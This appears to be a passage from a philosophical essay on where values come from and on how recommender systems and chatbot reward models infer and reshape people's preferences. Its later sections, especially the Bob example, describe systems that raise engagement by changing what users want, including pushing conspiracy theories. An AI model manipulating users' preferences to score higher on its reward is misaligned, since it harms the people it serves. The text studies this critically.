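Moral realists in the tradition of G. E. Moore can account for value without appealing to God or human nature. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore considers proposed definitions of "good", such as "what we desire to desire". He argues that we can understand such a definition and still sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good. He concludes that goodness is a property of its own, which no definition in other terms can capture. The standard reply is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Moore also asks readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thinks it is better for the beautiful one to exist. If so, its value can't come from anyone's enjoyment of it.

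Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), argues more directly against theories that derive reasons from desires. He imagines a man who knows all the facts, reasons without error, and has no desire to avoid future agony. If reasons come from desires, the man has no reason to avoid it. Parfit finds this unbelievable and infers that the reason comes from what agony is like. If he is right, a machine that removed someone's desire to avoid agony would not remove their reason to avoid it. A subjectivist can reply that nobody like this man exists, or accept that he has no reason to avoid agony, as Street accepts the parallel result for Caligula.

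David Enoch starts from deliberation, as Korsgaard does, but reaches a different conclusion. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he argues that someone who deliberates is trying to discover the right answer, and that people can't give up deliberating. He thinks this justifies believing in the normative facts that deliberation presupposes, much as scientists are justified in believing in the particles their best explanations require.

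The main objection to all three is that if moral facts cause nothing, it is hard to see how evolved creatures could have come to know them. Street compares the realist's position to that of a sailor who sets out for Bermuda but lets the wind and tides choose the course, and who would reach it only by a remarkable coincidence. Enoch replies that evolution selected for beliefs that helped our ancestors survive. Because survival is on the whole good, those beliefs would tend to be near the moral truth, even though they were not selected for being true.

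Enoch's reply about evolution doesn't apply to recommender systems, so a realist who accepts it still needs a different reply for them. A feed that selects for watch time pushes its users' beliefs towards whatever keeps them watching. For those beliefs to be close to the moral truth, watch time would have to be good in something like the way survival is, and hardly anyone thinks it is.

Realists have a standard for bad influence, which the idealising theories lacked. Parfit expects people to agree about what matters if they know the relevant facts, think carefully and are free from distorting influences. A desire theorist has trouble saying which influences distort, but a realist can say that they are the ones that lead people away from the truth. To apply this standard, though, Ana needs some access to the truth that the influence hasn't affected. If an app changed her views about promises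 but left her friends and books alone, she could check her new views against them. She would have few independent checks left if the system also selected her books and talked to her friends.

Realism also does little to settle the dispute between Ana and her twin. Parfit allows that what people happen to like affects which experiences are good for them. By June Ana enjoys sanding chairs, so even on his view she has a reason to do it that she did not have in January. The reasons that stay fixed when her tastes change are mostly reasons to meet her obligations to other people and to avoid things like agony.

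### Value in nature

Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, proposed in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) that the moral community includes soils, waters, plants and animals. Under his land ethic, an act is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". He argues partly from history. When Odysseus came home from Troy, he hanged a dozen slave girls, and nobody thought it wrong, because they were property. Ethics has since grown to cover all human beings, and Leopold regards land, which people still treat as property, as the next step.

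Holmes Rolston III, in *Environmental Ethics* (1988), argues that value was in nature before people arrived. A plant heals its wounds and grows towards the condition that is good for its kind, so things went well or badly for plants long before anybody cared. Rolston liked the story of a campground sign that asked visitors to leave the flowers for others to enjoy, and a later sign that said "Let the flowers live!", which appealed to the good of the flowers themselves.

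Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, called views like Leopold's "environmental fascism" because they might require sacrificing individuals, including people, for the good of the whole. J. Baird Callicott, Leopold's main philosophical defender, answers that the land ethic adds to older duties without cancelling them. The objection to Rolston is that things can be good for a thistle or a virus without anyone having a reason to promote them.

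If Rolston is right, a feed could make a million people indifferent to a marsh without reducing its value. But those people might then vote to drain it, so the marsh itself still depends on what they want. In this respect, nature-centred value differs from Moore's facts about goodness, which people cannot destroy. Leopold also thought that people can behave ethically only towards things they can see, feel, understand, love or otherwise believe in, and someone who spends her evenings indoors with a phone has less chance to relate to nature in these ways. Callicott traces the land ethic to feelings for our communities that evolution gave us. On his account, nature is valuable for its own sake, but its value comes from people valuing it. A machine that wore those feelings away in everyone would therefore damage the source of the value as well as people's access to it.

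### Values that arise between people

Confucian and Ubuntu ethics hold that value comes from human beings, but not from individuals considered separately. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, people become good by living well as children, friends or officials, and by practising the rituals that express respect. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont read this as the view that a person is the sum of her roles, with no separate self underneath. Other interpreters think this goes too far. On either reading, the argument starts from the observation that children learn to speak, care and judge from others, so nobody has values that came before all her relationships.

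Ubuntu is a southern African ethical tradition, summed up in the Nguni saying "a person is a person through other persons". In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), Thaddeus Metz turns it into the principle that acts are right to the extent that they produce harmony and reduce discord. Harmony combines a shared way of life with goodwill towards one another. Metz argues that this principle explains judgements that are common in Africa and that Western theories handle badly, such as that a majority shouldn't push a policy through when it could keep seeking consensus.

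The usual objection is that communities can be oppressive and roles unjust. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people become persons by degrees as a community incorporates them. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that this left too little room for individual rights and for criticising the community. Confucians have a partial answer, because their tradition expects children and ministers to protest when a father or ruler does wrong. Mencius, the most influential early Confucian after Confucius, says that a king who violates benevolence is no longer a king.

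These views protect Ana's values well if the app changes only her. Her obligations to her friends don't lapse when she stops enjoying their company, and her friends have a say in whether those obligations end. They will probably also notice that she has changed. A friend who calls to ask why she has missed three dinners gives her a check on the app that she couldn't have provided herself.

But machines now also mediate many relationships. Suppose Ana's assistant remembers her friends' birthdays and writes affectionate messages for her. Confucius complained that people thought feeding their parents made them good children. We feed dogs and horses too, he said, and without reverence there is no difference. The messages may please Ana's friends, but harmony in Metz's sense requires goodwill, and her friends can no longer tell from a message whether she felt any.

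A machine can also weaken a relationship without changing what anybody thinks of friendship. Suppose Ana's app shows her less of her friends' news because she rarely lingers on it, and shows them less of hers. Each concludes that the others have lost interest. After a year, little friendship is left for the value to arise from, though they would all still say in a survey that they value friendship as much as ever. Religion News Service reports a related warning from Leo XIV that people who talk to chatbots might lose the desire to seek other people. Those who hold a relational view should take this more seriously than the risk that users mistake a chatbot for a person, because a mistake is easier to correct than a lost desire.

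Mencius compares this kind of loss to the bare slopes of Ox Mountain. Trees once covered it, but people cut them down and grazed cattle on the new shoots, until visitors supposed it had always been bare. He believed that the shoots, like human goodness, would return if left alone. His optimism may be justified, and technology that mediates relationships is not always harmful. Letters and telephones have long kept families together, and a group chat can do the same. Much depends on whether the system selects for contact between people or for time spent on the system. On these accounts, a system that damages relationships damages both the source of people's values and their access to those values.

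### Nobody was unshaped to begin with

The French philosopher Michel Foucault would have denied that Ana in January was the original Ana, as the comparison with Ana in June suggests. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975) he describes how prisons, schools and barracks used timetables, examinations and constant inspection to train people to supervise themselves. His best-known example is the Panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching and would behave as if one always was. For Foucault, power produces people of a certain kind, along with their desires and their ideas of what is normal, as well as restraining people who already have desires of their own. Ana's wish to be reliable and her guilt about a wasted evening also have a history of this sort.

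This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect people's authentic values by restoring them to an unshaped state. It doesn't follow that all shaping is equally acceptable. Nancy Fraser and Jürgen Habermas objected that Foucault writes as if people should resist domination but offers no standard by which it is wrong. In a 1984 interview he moved towards one by distinguishing relations of power that people can still contest and reverse from states of domination, in which they hardly can. In Ana's case, we can use this distinction to ask whether she can change what the app selects, leave it without losing her friends, or challenge the company that runs it. These questions are useful, but they assume that being able to resist is valuable, and Foucault says little about why it is.

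Rosi Braidotti, an Italian-Australian philosopher, develops a more positive view in *The Posthuman* (2013). She argues that the "Man" of humanism was in practice European, male and able-bodied, so many people never fully counted as human. She instead describes a subject that consists of its relations with other people, animals, technology and the earth. Her ethics is meant to increase the subject's capacity to form such relations and to act. On this view, a phone doesn't contaminate Ana, because she was never self-contained. Braidotti is still critical of the technology industry and of an economy that turns living things into goods and data for sale.

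Braidotti's critics can ask what separates relations that increase Ana's capacities from those that exhaust her. The app connects her to thousands of furniture restorers and leaves her too tired to see anyone. Braidotti could call that a depletion of Ana's powers, but this seems right because the exhaustion is bad for Ana. Without some account of what is good for the beings in a network, we can't tell a good network from a bad one by counting connections.

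### Information flow as the supreme value

Dataism places the source of value entirely outside living beings. The blog Afflictor reprints a passage from Harari's *Homo Deus* that gives the dataists' argument for what they value.

1. Life is the movement of information.
2. Life is good.
3. So we should extend, deepen and spread the flow of information in the universe.

If the argument works, human beings are only tools for building a cosmic data-processing system, and preference shaping does not threaten value. An app that keeps Ana watching until one in the morning produces more data than an early night would, so a strict dataist should approve of it. Dataism makes value very secure against changes in what Ana wants because it gives her wants no weight.

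Even if organisms are algorithms and all life consists of moving information, the argument fails, because other moving information may lack whatever makes life good. Novels consist of ink on paper, and some novels are very good, but it doesn't follow that we should put more ink on paper. The second premise is also a problem, because in the reprinted passage it reads "if we think that life is good". Dataism's supreme value then depends on a human judgement, which a machine could change.

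Critics have mostly attacked the move from science to value. A 2018 review of the book in Public Discourse observes that dataism adds normative claims to the biology, for instance that complex information structures are better than simple ones. Such claims may be consistent with science, but they do not follow from it. *Are We Algorithms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better science does not refute humanism either, because humanism is a commitment to the dignity and value of individual experience, which new knowledge cannot simply supersede. Leo XIV objects even to the starting point, warning against the pretence that "data and performance" can express everything, "including the mystery of the person", according to OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'*.

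The claim that algorithms deserve authority because they process information better has a close parallel in theology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that greater power and knowledge can't fully explain why God alone should have the standing to hold people to account, because standing is a question of entitlement. If even omniscience doesn't by itself entitle God to judge Ana, then an app isn't entitled to judge her just because it knows her viewing history.

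A dataist's best defence of the claim probably comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. He excludes matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. If an algorithm were much better than Ana at identifying which treatment would cure her, she would have good reason to follow its recommendation. But this defence assumes that Ana has a reason to get well, and that reason doesn't come from the algorithm. Better processing may give the algorithm better access to what is valuable, and so some authority over decisions, but it doesn't make information flow the source of value.

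A dataist can reach that further conclusion only by holding that information matters for its own sake. The philosopher Luciano Floridi comes closest to this view in *The Ethics of Information* (2013), though his theory is different. He holds that everything that exists, considered as a structure of information, has some minimal worth, which other considerations can outweigh. This would give Ana a claim to protection, since she is a very rich structure, but it assigns no worth to data traffic as such. A dataist can also reply that humanists have no proof that experience matters, because every theory of value rests on some claim it cannot prove.

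Even so, some stopping places are more believable than others. We can use Moore's method of comparing worlds on two universes without conscious beings, one silent and the other full of machines exchanging enormous amounts of data. If the busy universe seems no better, the data flow probably has no value in itself. By contrast, most people who have had a toothache don't need a theory to know that pain matters. A dataist may reply that these reactions belong to a humanist age and will change. They might, especially if machines teach people. But if a machine trained people to prefer the busy universe, it would only change their beliefs about value, and their new preference would not be evidence that they had been wrong before.

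## How machines infer what a person wants

A recommender system uses a record of what a user and others did with earlier items to predict what she will do with new ones. Its operators treat these predictions as a guide to what she wants. The system has no access to God's commands or to what she would want after a year of reflection. The knowledge challenge, the claim that a machine can identify what people want more accurately than they can, depends partly on how good a guide these predictions are.

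### From millions of items to one screen

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design of a recommender from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They describe four stages. In moderation, automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. The remaining pool can run to billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). Candidate generation cuts it to about 500 that might plausibly interest the user. Where people follow one another, the candidates may simply be new posts from the accounts they follow. Elsewhere, a small, fast model often does a rough version of the job that a larger model does next.

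To rank the candidates, the larger model estimates the probability that the user will like each one, comment on it, share it and so on. A formula combines these estimates into one score, and the system sorts the candidates by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, for instance by spreading out posts when the top five all come from the same account.

At the ranking stage, the company has to decide how much weight to give a comment compared with a like, and data about Ana's behaviour doesn't determine the answer. Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies favour one kind of engagement, such as watch time, while others let software tune the weights to raise a single measure, such as how many users come back. Companies also adjust the weights when they redesign the interface, because a bigger like button collects more likes and each one then means less.

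### Two posts for Ana

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes their simplified version of the scoring formula, in which "Pr" stands for a predicted probability and dwell time is how long the user spends looking at the item:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Suppose Ana opens a social media app and the system is choosing between two posts for the top of her feed. One is a stranger's furious post accusing a restorer of ruining an antique table. The other is a friend's photo of last week's dinner, with a question about who is free on Saturday. The predictions below are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

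| Term | Weight | Quarrel: prediction | Quarrel: points | Invitation: prediction | Invitation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Share | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 1.5 | 6.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.20 | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |
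| Total | | | 4.15 | | 3.70 |

The quarrel ranks first, though Ana would pick the invitation at once if asked. This can happen even when every prediction is right. She would spend a minute and a half on the quarrel, because it takes that long to find out what happened to the table. If the company lowered the weight on dwell time from 4 to 3, the quarrel would score 2.65 and the invitation 3.20, so the invitation would rank first even though the company had learned nothing new about Ana.

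In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, released the code and weights of its main feed. Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link and −234 for reporting it. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of that action, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers explained that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.012.

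When Twitter first published weights in 2023, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In the 2026 list, it counts for five. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but it's hard to believe that replying became five times weaker as a sign of what people want.

### One click, several explanations

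Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. He gives six explanations for the pause, all of which would be logged as the same twelve seconds. He may like such videos and want more of them, or the video may have caught his eye even though he thinks watching it is a waste of time. He may have watched because he hated it, or he may not have been watching at all because his spouse had started talking to him.

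When two explanations predict exactly the same data, collecting more data of that kind doesn't help choose between them. Statisticians call this an identification problem. One version of Ana might enjoy the furniture clips and be glad she watched, while another watches out of habit and resents it. If their watch times match to the second, a system that learns only from watch times can't distinguish them, even with ten years of data, and will give them the same feed.

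In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen criticized revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. Brown illustrates the problem with a smoker lighting a cigarette, who may be enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen concluded that we also need introspection and discussion to find out what people prefer.

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that what people say is no more reliable than what they do. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that answered said no. Neither the owners' actions nor their answers would have been enough on their own to show what they valued.

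People's choices also conflict with one another. Brown reports an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which participants could set limits on their phones that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Setting a limit and watching another clip are both choices, though a feed normally records only the watching. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to decide which of the two shows what the person wants.

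Ana could try to teach the system by refusing to open some items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, uses a mathematical model to work out what this would take. In the model, each user has a deliberate side that decides whether to open an item and an impulsive side that decides how long to stay. Suppose Ana spends an average of ten minutes on each tempting clip she opens and four on each clip she gets more out of. If she opens everything, a system that maximises viewing time will show her the tempting clips. To change this, she has to open fewer than 40% of them, since 40% of ten minutes is four minutes, and she gives up a little pleasure each time she refuses one.

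In Shirali's model this is worth it only for users who look far enough ahead, and everyone else ends up serving the system's objective. But even a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can make the task much easier. Some feeds already have something similar. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* welcomes the heavy weight Twitter gave to predicted negative feedback in 2023, because it let users improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want.

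### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking, run over two weeks in February 2023 to measure the gap between engagement and what users say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

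Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the algorithm was succeeding by the standard of revealed preference, even though users rated its choices only slightly higher than a list of recent posts.

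The researchers also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own ratings. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. A company that ranks by what people say they want may therefore build a politer feed that seldom challenges them. Milli and colleagues caution that a larger pool might have contained civil posts from opponents that users would have welcomed. Their sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and it captured a single moment.

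A quick answer to "do you want to see tweets like this?" also falls short of what Brandt or Railton meant by an informed desire. The audit shows that engagement and survey answers disagree as measures of preference. This undermines the assumption that users want whatever they engage with, but it doesn't show that their survey answers express their values.

### How chatbots learn from comparisons

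Developers of chatbots rely less on clicks and more on comparisons. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward function, a numerical score that the chatbot is then trained to maximise. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*:

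Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater chooses A is one half. If raters choose A three times out of four, the difference in scores is about 1.1. Every rater could find A a little better and pick it 75% of the time, or three quarters of raters could always want A, a brisk answer, while the rest always want B, a gentle one. In the second case, a single score for each answer reflects what the majority wants but misdescribes the raters who want B.

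Comparisons avoid some of the trouble with clicks, since people don't rate an answer because someone interrupted them. But raters often judge answers to other people's questions, and they judge within minutes. They may like a confident paragraph that a person acting on it would regret. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also cites experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow. A reward function fitted to such choices will still produce a score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* traces the general approach to a set of theses, including that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of preferences that such a function can represent. One function can represent Ana's noon and midnight preferences only if it includes the time of day, and even then it doesn't determine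 which preference to serve.

### From choice to welfare

Even if a company solved the identification problem and knew exactly which clips Ana preferred, showing them to her might not be good for her. In *Anti-preferences*, the legal scholar Kreitner separates the gap between choice and preference from the gap between preference and welfare. He thinks preference satisfaction is a workable standard where both gaps are bridged, but that people should be very wary of it where either remains.

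Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems has bridged neither. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers commonly describe recommenders as estimating users' preferences in order to recommend items that are good for them.
2. This amounts to a moral justification, on which recommenders do good by satisfying preferences.
3. The justification needs a coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are related.
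4. The field has no such account, and gestures instead at economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since discredited.
5. So the justification fails as it stands.

Khosrowi and Beck's conclusion is about the justification, so they could accept that many recommendations make people better off. They also sketch a research programme to supply the missing theory. In *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions*, published by Tech Policy Press, a group of economists trace measures such as daily active users and time spent viewing to the same source in economics, an unstated logic of revealed preference.

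A company might reply that it promised only to help people find things, as a library catalogue does, not to improve their lives. This is plausible when Ana searches for "how to fix a wobbly chair", because she has set the goal and can tell whether the result meets it. It is much less plausible when an app plays her another clip after midnight without being asked.

Engineers can also argue that they need only evidence of welfare, not a finished theory of it. Doctors measured fevers long before they understood infection, but they could check their thermometers against whether patients recovered. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of evaluating recommenders treats behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction, so researchers check predicted clicks against actual clicks. For the engineers' argument to work, they would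 have to check recommendations against something other than behaviour, such as whether users are glad of them a month later. Some companies have moved in this direction. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* reports that Meta and others have been working direct user feedback into their rankings.

*Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) tries to supply the missing account by proposing to replace click maximisation with an explicit model of what a purchase is worth to the buyer. It relies on the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Suppose Ana picks a cooking clip and a furniture clip equally often. If the app adds a second furniture clip almost identical to the first, the axiom implies that she will pick cooking a third of the time, but she will probably still pick it about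 half the time. The paper acknowledges that the axiom may fail. Even if it held, it would help mainly with the first of Kreitner's gaps. Khosrowi and Beck's criticism therefore seems right about feeds, and weaker for something like groceries, where people choose familiar goods, pay for them and soon find out if they chose badly.

### Preferences that form when somebody asks

So far, the difficulty has been finding preferences that people already have. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. They offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. In a typical pair from this line of research, one bet gives an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and the other a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. People tend to choose the likelier win, but when asked to price each bet, they tend to price the long shot higher. In the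 first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the likelier win. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers using their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

If people looked up a ranking in their heads, choosing and pricing should give the same answer. Slovic explains that the question affects what people attend to. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the $40 and adjust too little for the poor odds. When they choose, they give the odds more weight. He concluded that people often construct a preference as they answer, and that different ways of asking can lead them to construct different ones. Ana might give one honest answer by pressing a "more like this" button and another when asked how she'd like to spend her evenings, with no earlier preference to determine which is right.

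People already hold some preferences before they face a choice, as most parents do for their children's survival. They seem most likely to construct preferences on the spot when options are unfamiliar or trade-offs are awkward, and both are common in a feed of things the user has never seen.

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it*, offer a rival explanation for preferences that look constructed. In their model, a consumer has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. She estimates them from how much she enjoyed past experiences, and misjudges them when things always come in the same combinations. Ana's furniture clips, for example, always come with a blanket, a quiet flat and nobody needing anything from her. She thinks she enjoys the furniture, though she may mostly have enjoyed the quiet. An evening of silence without the phone would help her find out. Della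 Lena and colleagues show that consumers learn their tastes more slowly from bundles built around what is already popular, and faster from bundles that break up the usual combinations.

Their model suits new experiences better than Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, since people know what $4 is worth to them. The two explanations also affect the knowledge challenge differently. If tastes are fixed but poorly known, a machine with better data could discover Ana's before she does. If she constructs a preference when she answers, the machine has nothing to discover beforehand and can at most predict her answer.

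### Testing the machine against the person

In *Homo Deus*, Harari cites a 2015 study of Facebook users by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell as a sign of what is coming. Over 86,000 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared which pages they had liked. The researchers trained a model to predict the questionnaire scores from the likes, and asked friends to rate some of the volunteers. The model's predictions correlated with people's own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. With 10 likes, the model was more accurate than a work colleague, and with 300 it was about as accurate as a spouse.

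A correlation of 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the differences between people. The friends could also express what they knew only through a ten-item questionnaire. The main problem with Harari's use of the study is that the researchers measured accuracy against each person's own answers. If the model rated someone as less sociable than she rated herself, they counted that as the model's mistake. The test can therefore show that a model judges someone's personality better than her friends do, but not better than she does. For a few outcomes, such as substance use, the model's personality scores did predict better than the scores from people's own answers. But that comparison leaves out what people know about themselves directly, such as whether they smoke.

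In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model's answers matched the participants' about 69% of the time. The participants themselves repeated only 81% of their answers two weeks later. The study's main result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants, is the ratio of these two figures. The simulations were less accurate at predicting what participants did with money in economic games.

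Researchers at Columbia University, including Olivier Toubia and Tianyi Peng, followed in 2025 with "digital twins", models that receive one person's answers to several hundred questions and then predict that person's answers to new ones. They built the twins from a panel of about 2,000 Americans. In an early test, the twins matched people's actual answers about 72% of the time, while people asked again matched their own earlier answers 82% of the time. A much harder test followed, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was only about 0.2, and the twins were modestly more accurate than a model without the personal data.

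Predictions can be highly accurate and still correlate weakly with people's answers. If 80 people out of 100 say they would return a lost wallet, a program that answers yes for everyone is right 80% of the time but can't identify any of the other 20. Much of a twin's success may come from predicting what people in general say. Newer language models may do better than those of 2025, but a better model of people in general won't supply facts about Ana that nobody recorded.

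A machine could still predict what Ana does better than she can. Suppose she says at dinner that she will be asleep by half past eleven, and the app predicts one o'clock. On most nights the app may well be right, though partly because it keeps her up. She would be sensible to believe the prediction and put the phone in another room. But when she says that her friends matter more to her than the clips, she isn't making a prediction, so another late night doesn't prove her wrong.

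To learn about Ana's values, a system would need different data: what she regrets, what limits she sets in advance, and what she says after thinking and talking it over. Accurate predictions of these would be evidence of what she values, and sometimes better evidence than her first answer. They would help less with questions she hasn't settled. If Ana is trying to work out whether a choir is worth giving up the dinners for, a correct forecast that she will choose the choir doesn't answer her question.

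## How a system that learns preferences comes to change them

If an app predicts that Ana will join a choir and starts showing her choirs, the prediction may come true partly because of what the app showed her. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, as long as the app acts on its predictions, Ana responds to what it shows her, and the company trains the next version on her responses.

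### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. They count recommendations as another case because these shape preferences and so affect what people consume.

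Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, *D*(θ) for the data people produce while that model is in use, and ℓ(*Z*; θ) for the model's error on one piece of data, *Z*. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ)

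No other model has a smaller average error on the data people produce while θₛ is in use, so a company that retrains on those data gets the same model back. "Stable" describes only the model here, and users' preferences may have changed a lot before the model settled.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definition with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Their formulas can also describe Ana's app, here with invented numbers. Suppose she would finish 70% of furniture clips if the app treated all clips alike. The app shows a clip more prominently the further its prediction is above 50%, which makes her keener on clips of that kind. For every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, the share she finishes rises by 2 points.

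The company fits its first model to the old data, and the model predicts 70%. With that model in use, Ana finishes 74%. The company retrains, the new model predicts 74%, and she finishes 74.8%. After a few more rounds, the prediction and her behaviour meet at 75%, the stable point. The company itself caused 5 of those 75 points, but because the model's accuracy improved at every step, it could easily conclude that it has got to know Ana better.

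Retraining takes each new batch of data as given. A system that allowed for its own influence could reduce its average error further. With these numbers, its error would be lowest if it predicted 83%, although Ana would then finish only about 77% of clips. Someone who finishes 77% of clips is slightly easier to predict than someone who finishes 75%, and this lowers the average error by more than overstating her interest raises it.

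Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), gives a condition that guarantees it will, ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data can shift when the model changes a little, γ how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β how abruptly the slope of the error can change. Roughly, retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to the model, but may keep changing the model indefinitely if they respond strongly.

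According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), retraining can also settle at different stable points depending on where it starts. This is a bigger problem for anyone who derives values from preferences. Depending on its first guess about Ana, an app could end up accurately predicting that she loves furniture clips or accurately predicting that she loves cooking clips. Testing those predictions would not show which she preferred before. Coherence fails here because the values we derive from her preferences depend on a program's first guess.

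A stable model is not necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model's error can exceed the lowest achievable error by any amount, and gives an example in which retraining converges on the worst available model. "Good" and "worst" here refer only to the error the company has chosen to measure, not to anyone's welfare.

The framework of Perdomo and colleagues is limited by its assumption that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when a company deploys it. Under that assumption, if the app went back to treating all clips alike, Ana would immediately finish 70% of the furniture clips again. Describing a taste that outlasts the app that produced it requires a framework that keeps track of the person's state.

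### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a system whose actions can change how a person evaluates what it does. In the usual mathematics of sequential decisions, each action changes the situation and a fixed reward function scores the result. The system's task is to find the way of acting that earns the highest total. In the paper's model, actions can also change the reward function, which represents the person's evaluation and depends on their preferences, beliefs and moods at the time.

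In one example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing lets him return to his original outlook. Original Bob scores each step of being shown the theories at −100 and each step of being left alone at 10. Changed Bob scores them at +100 and −100. Which action has the higher total over ten steps therefore depends on whose scores we use.

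| What the system does | Scored by Bob as he is at each step | Scored by original Bob | Scored by changed Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes ten times | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Does nothing ten times | +100 | +100 | −1,000 |

The +800 consists of one push that original Bob scores at −100 and nine that changed Bob scores at +100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for the results of its actions, in effect score this way. Their reward is usually engagement, and each click reflects the user's preferences at the moment he clicks. Changing Bob's mind is therefore another way to get more clicks, like choosing a better thumbnail, and no engineer has to decide that his later preferences should count for more than his earlier ones.

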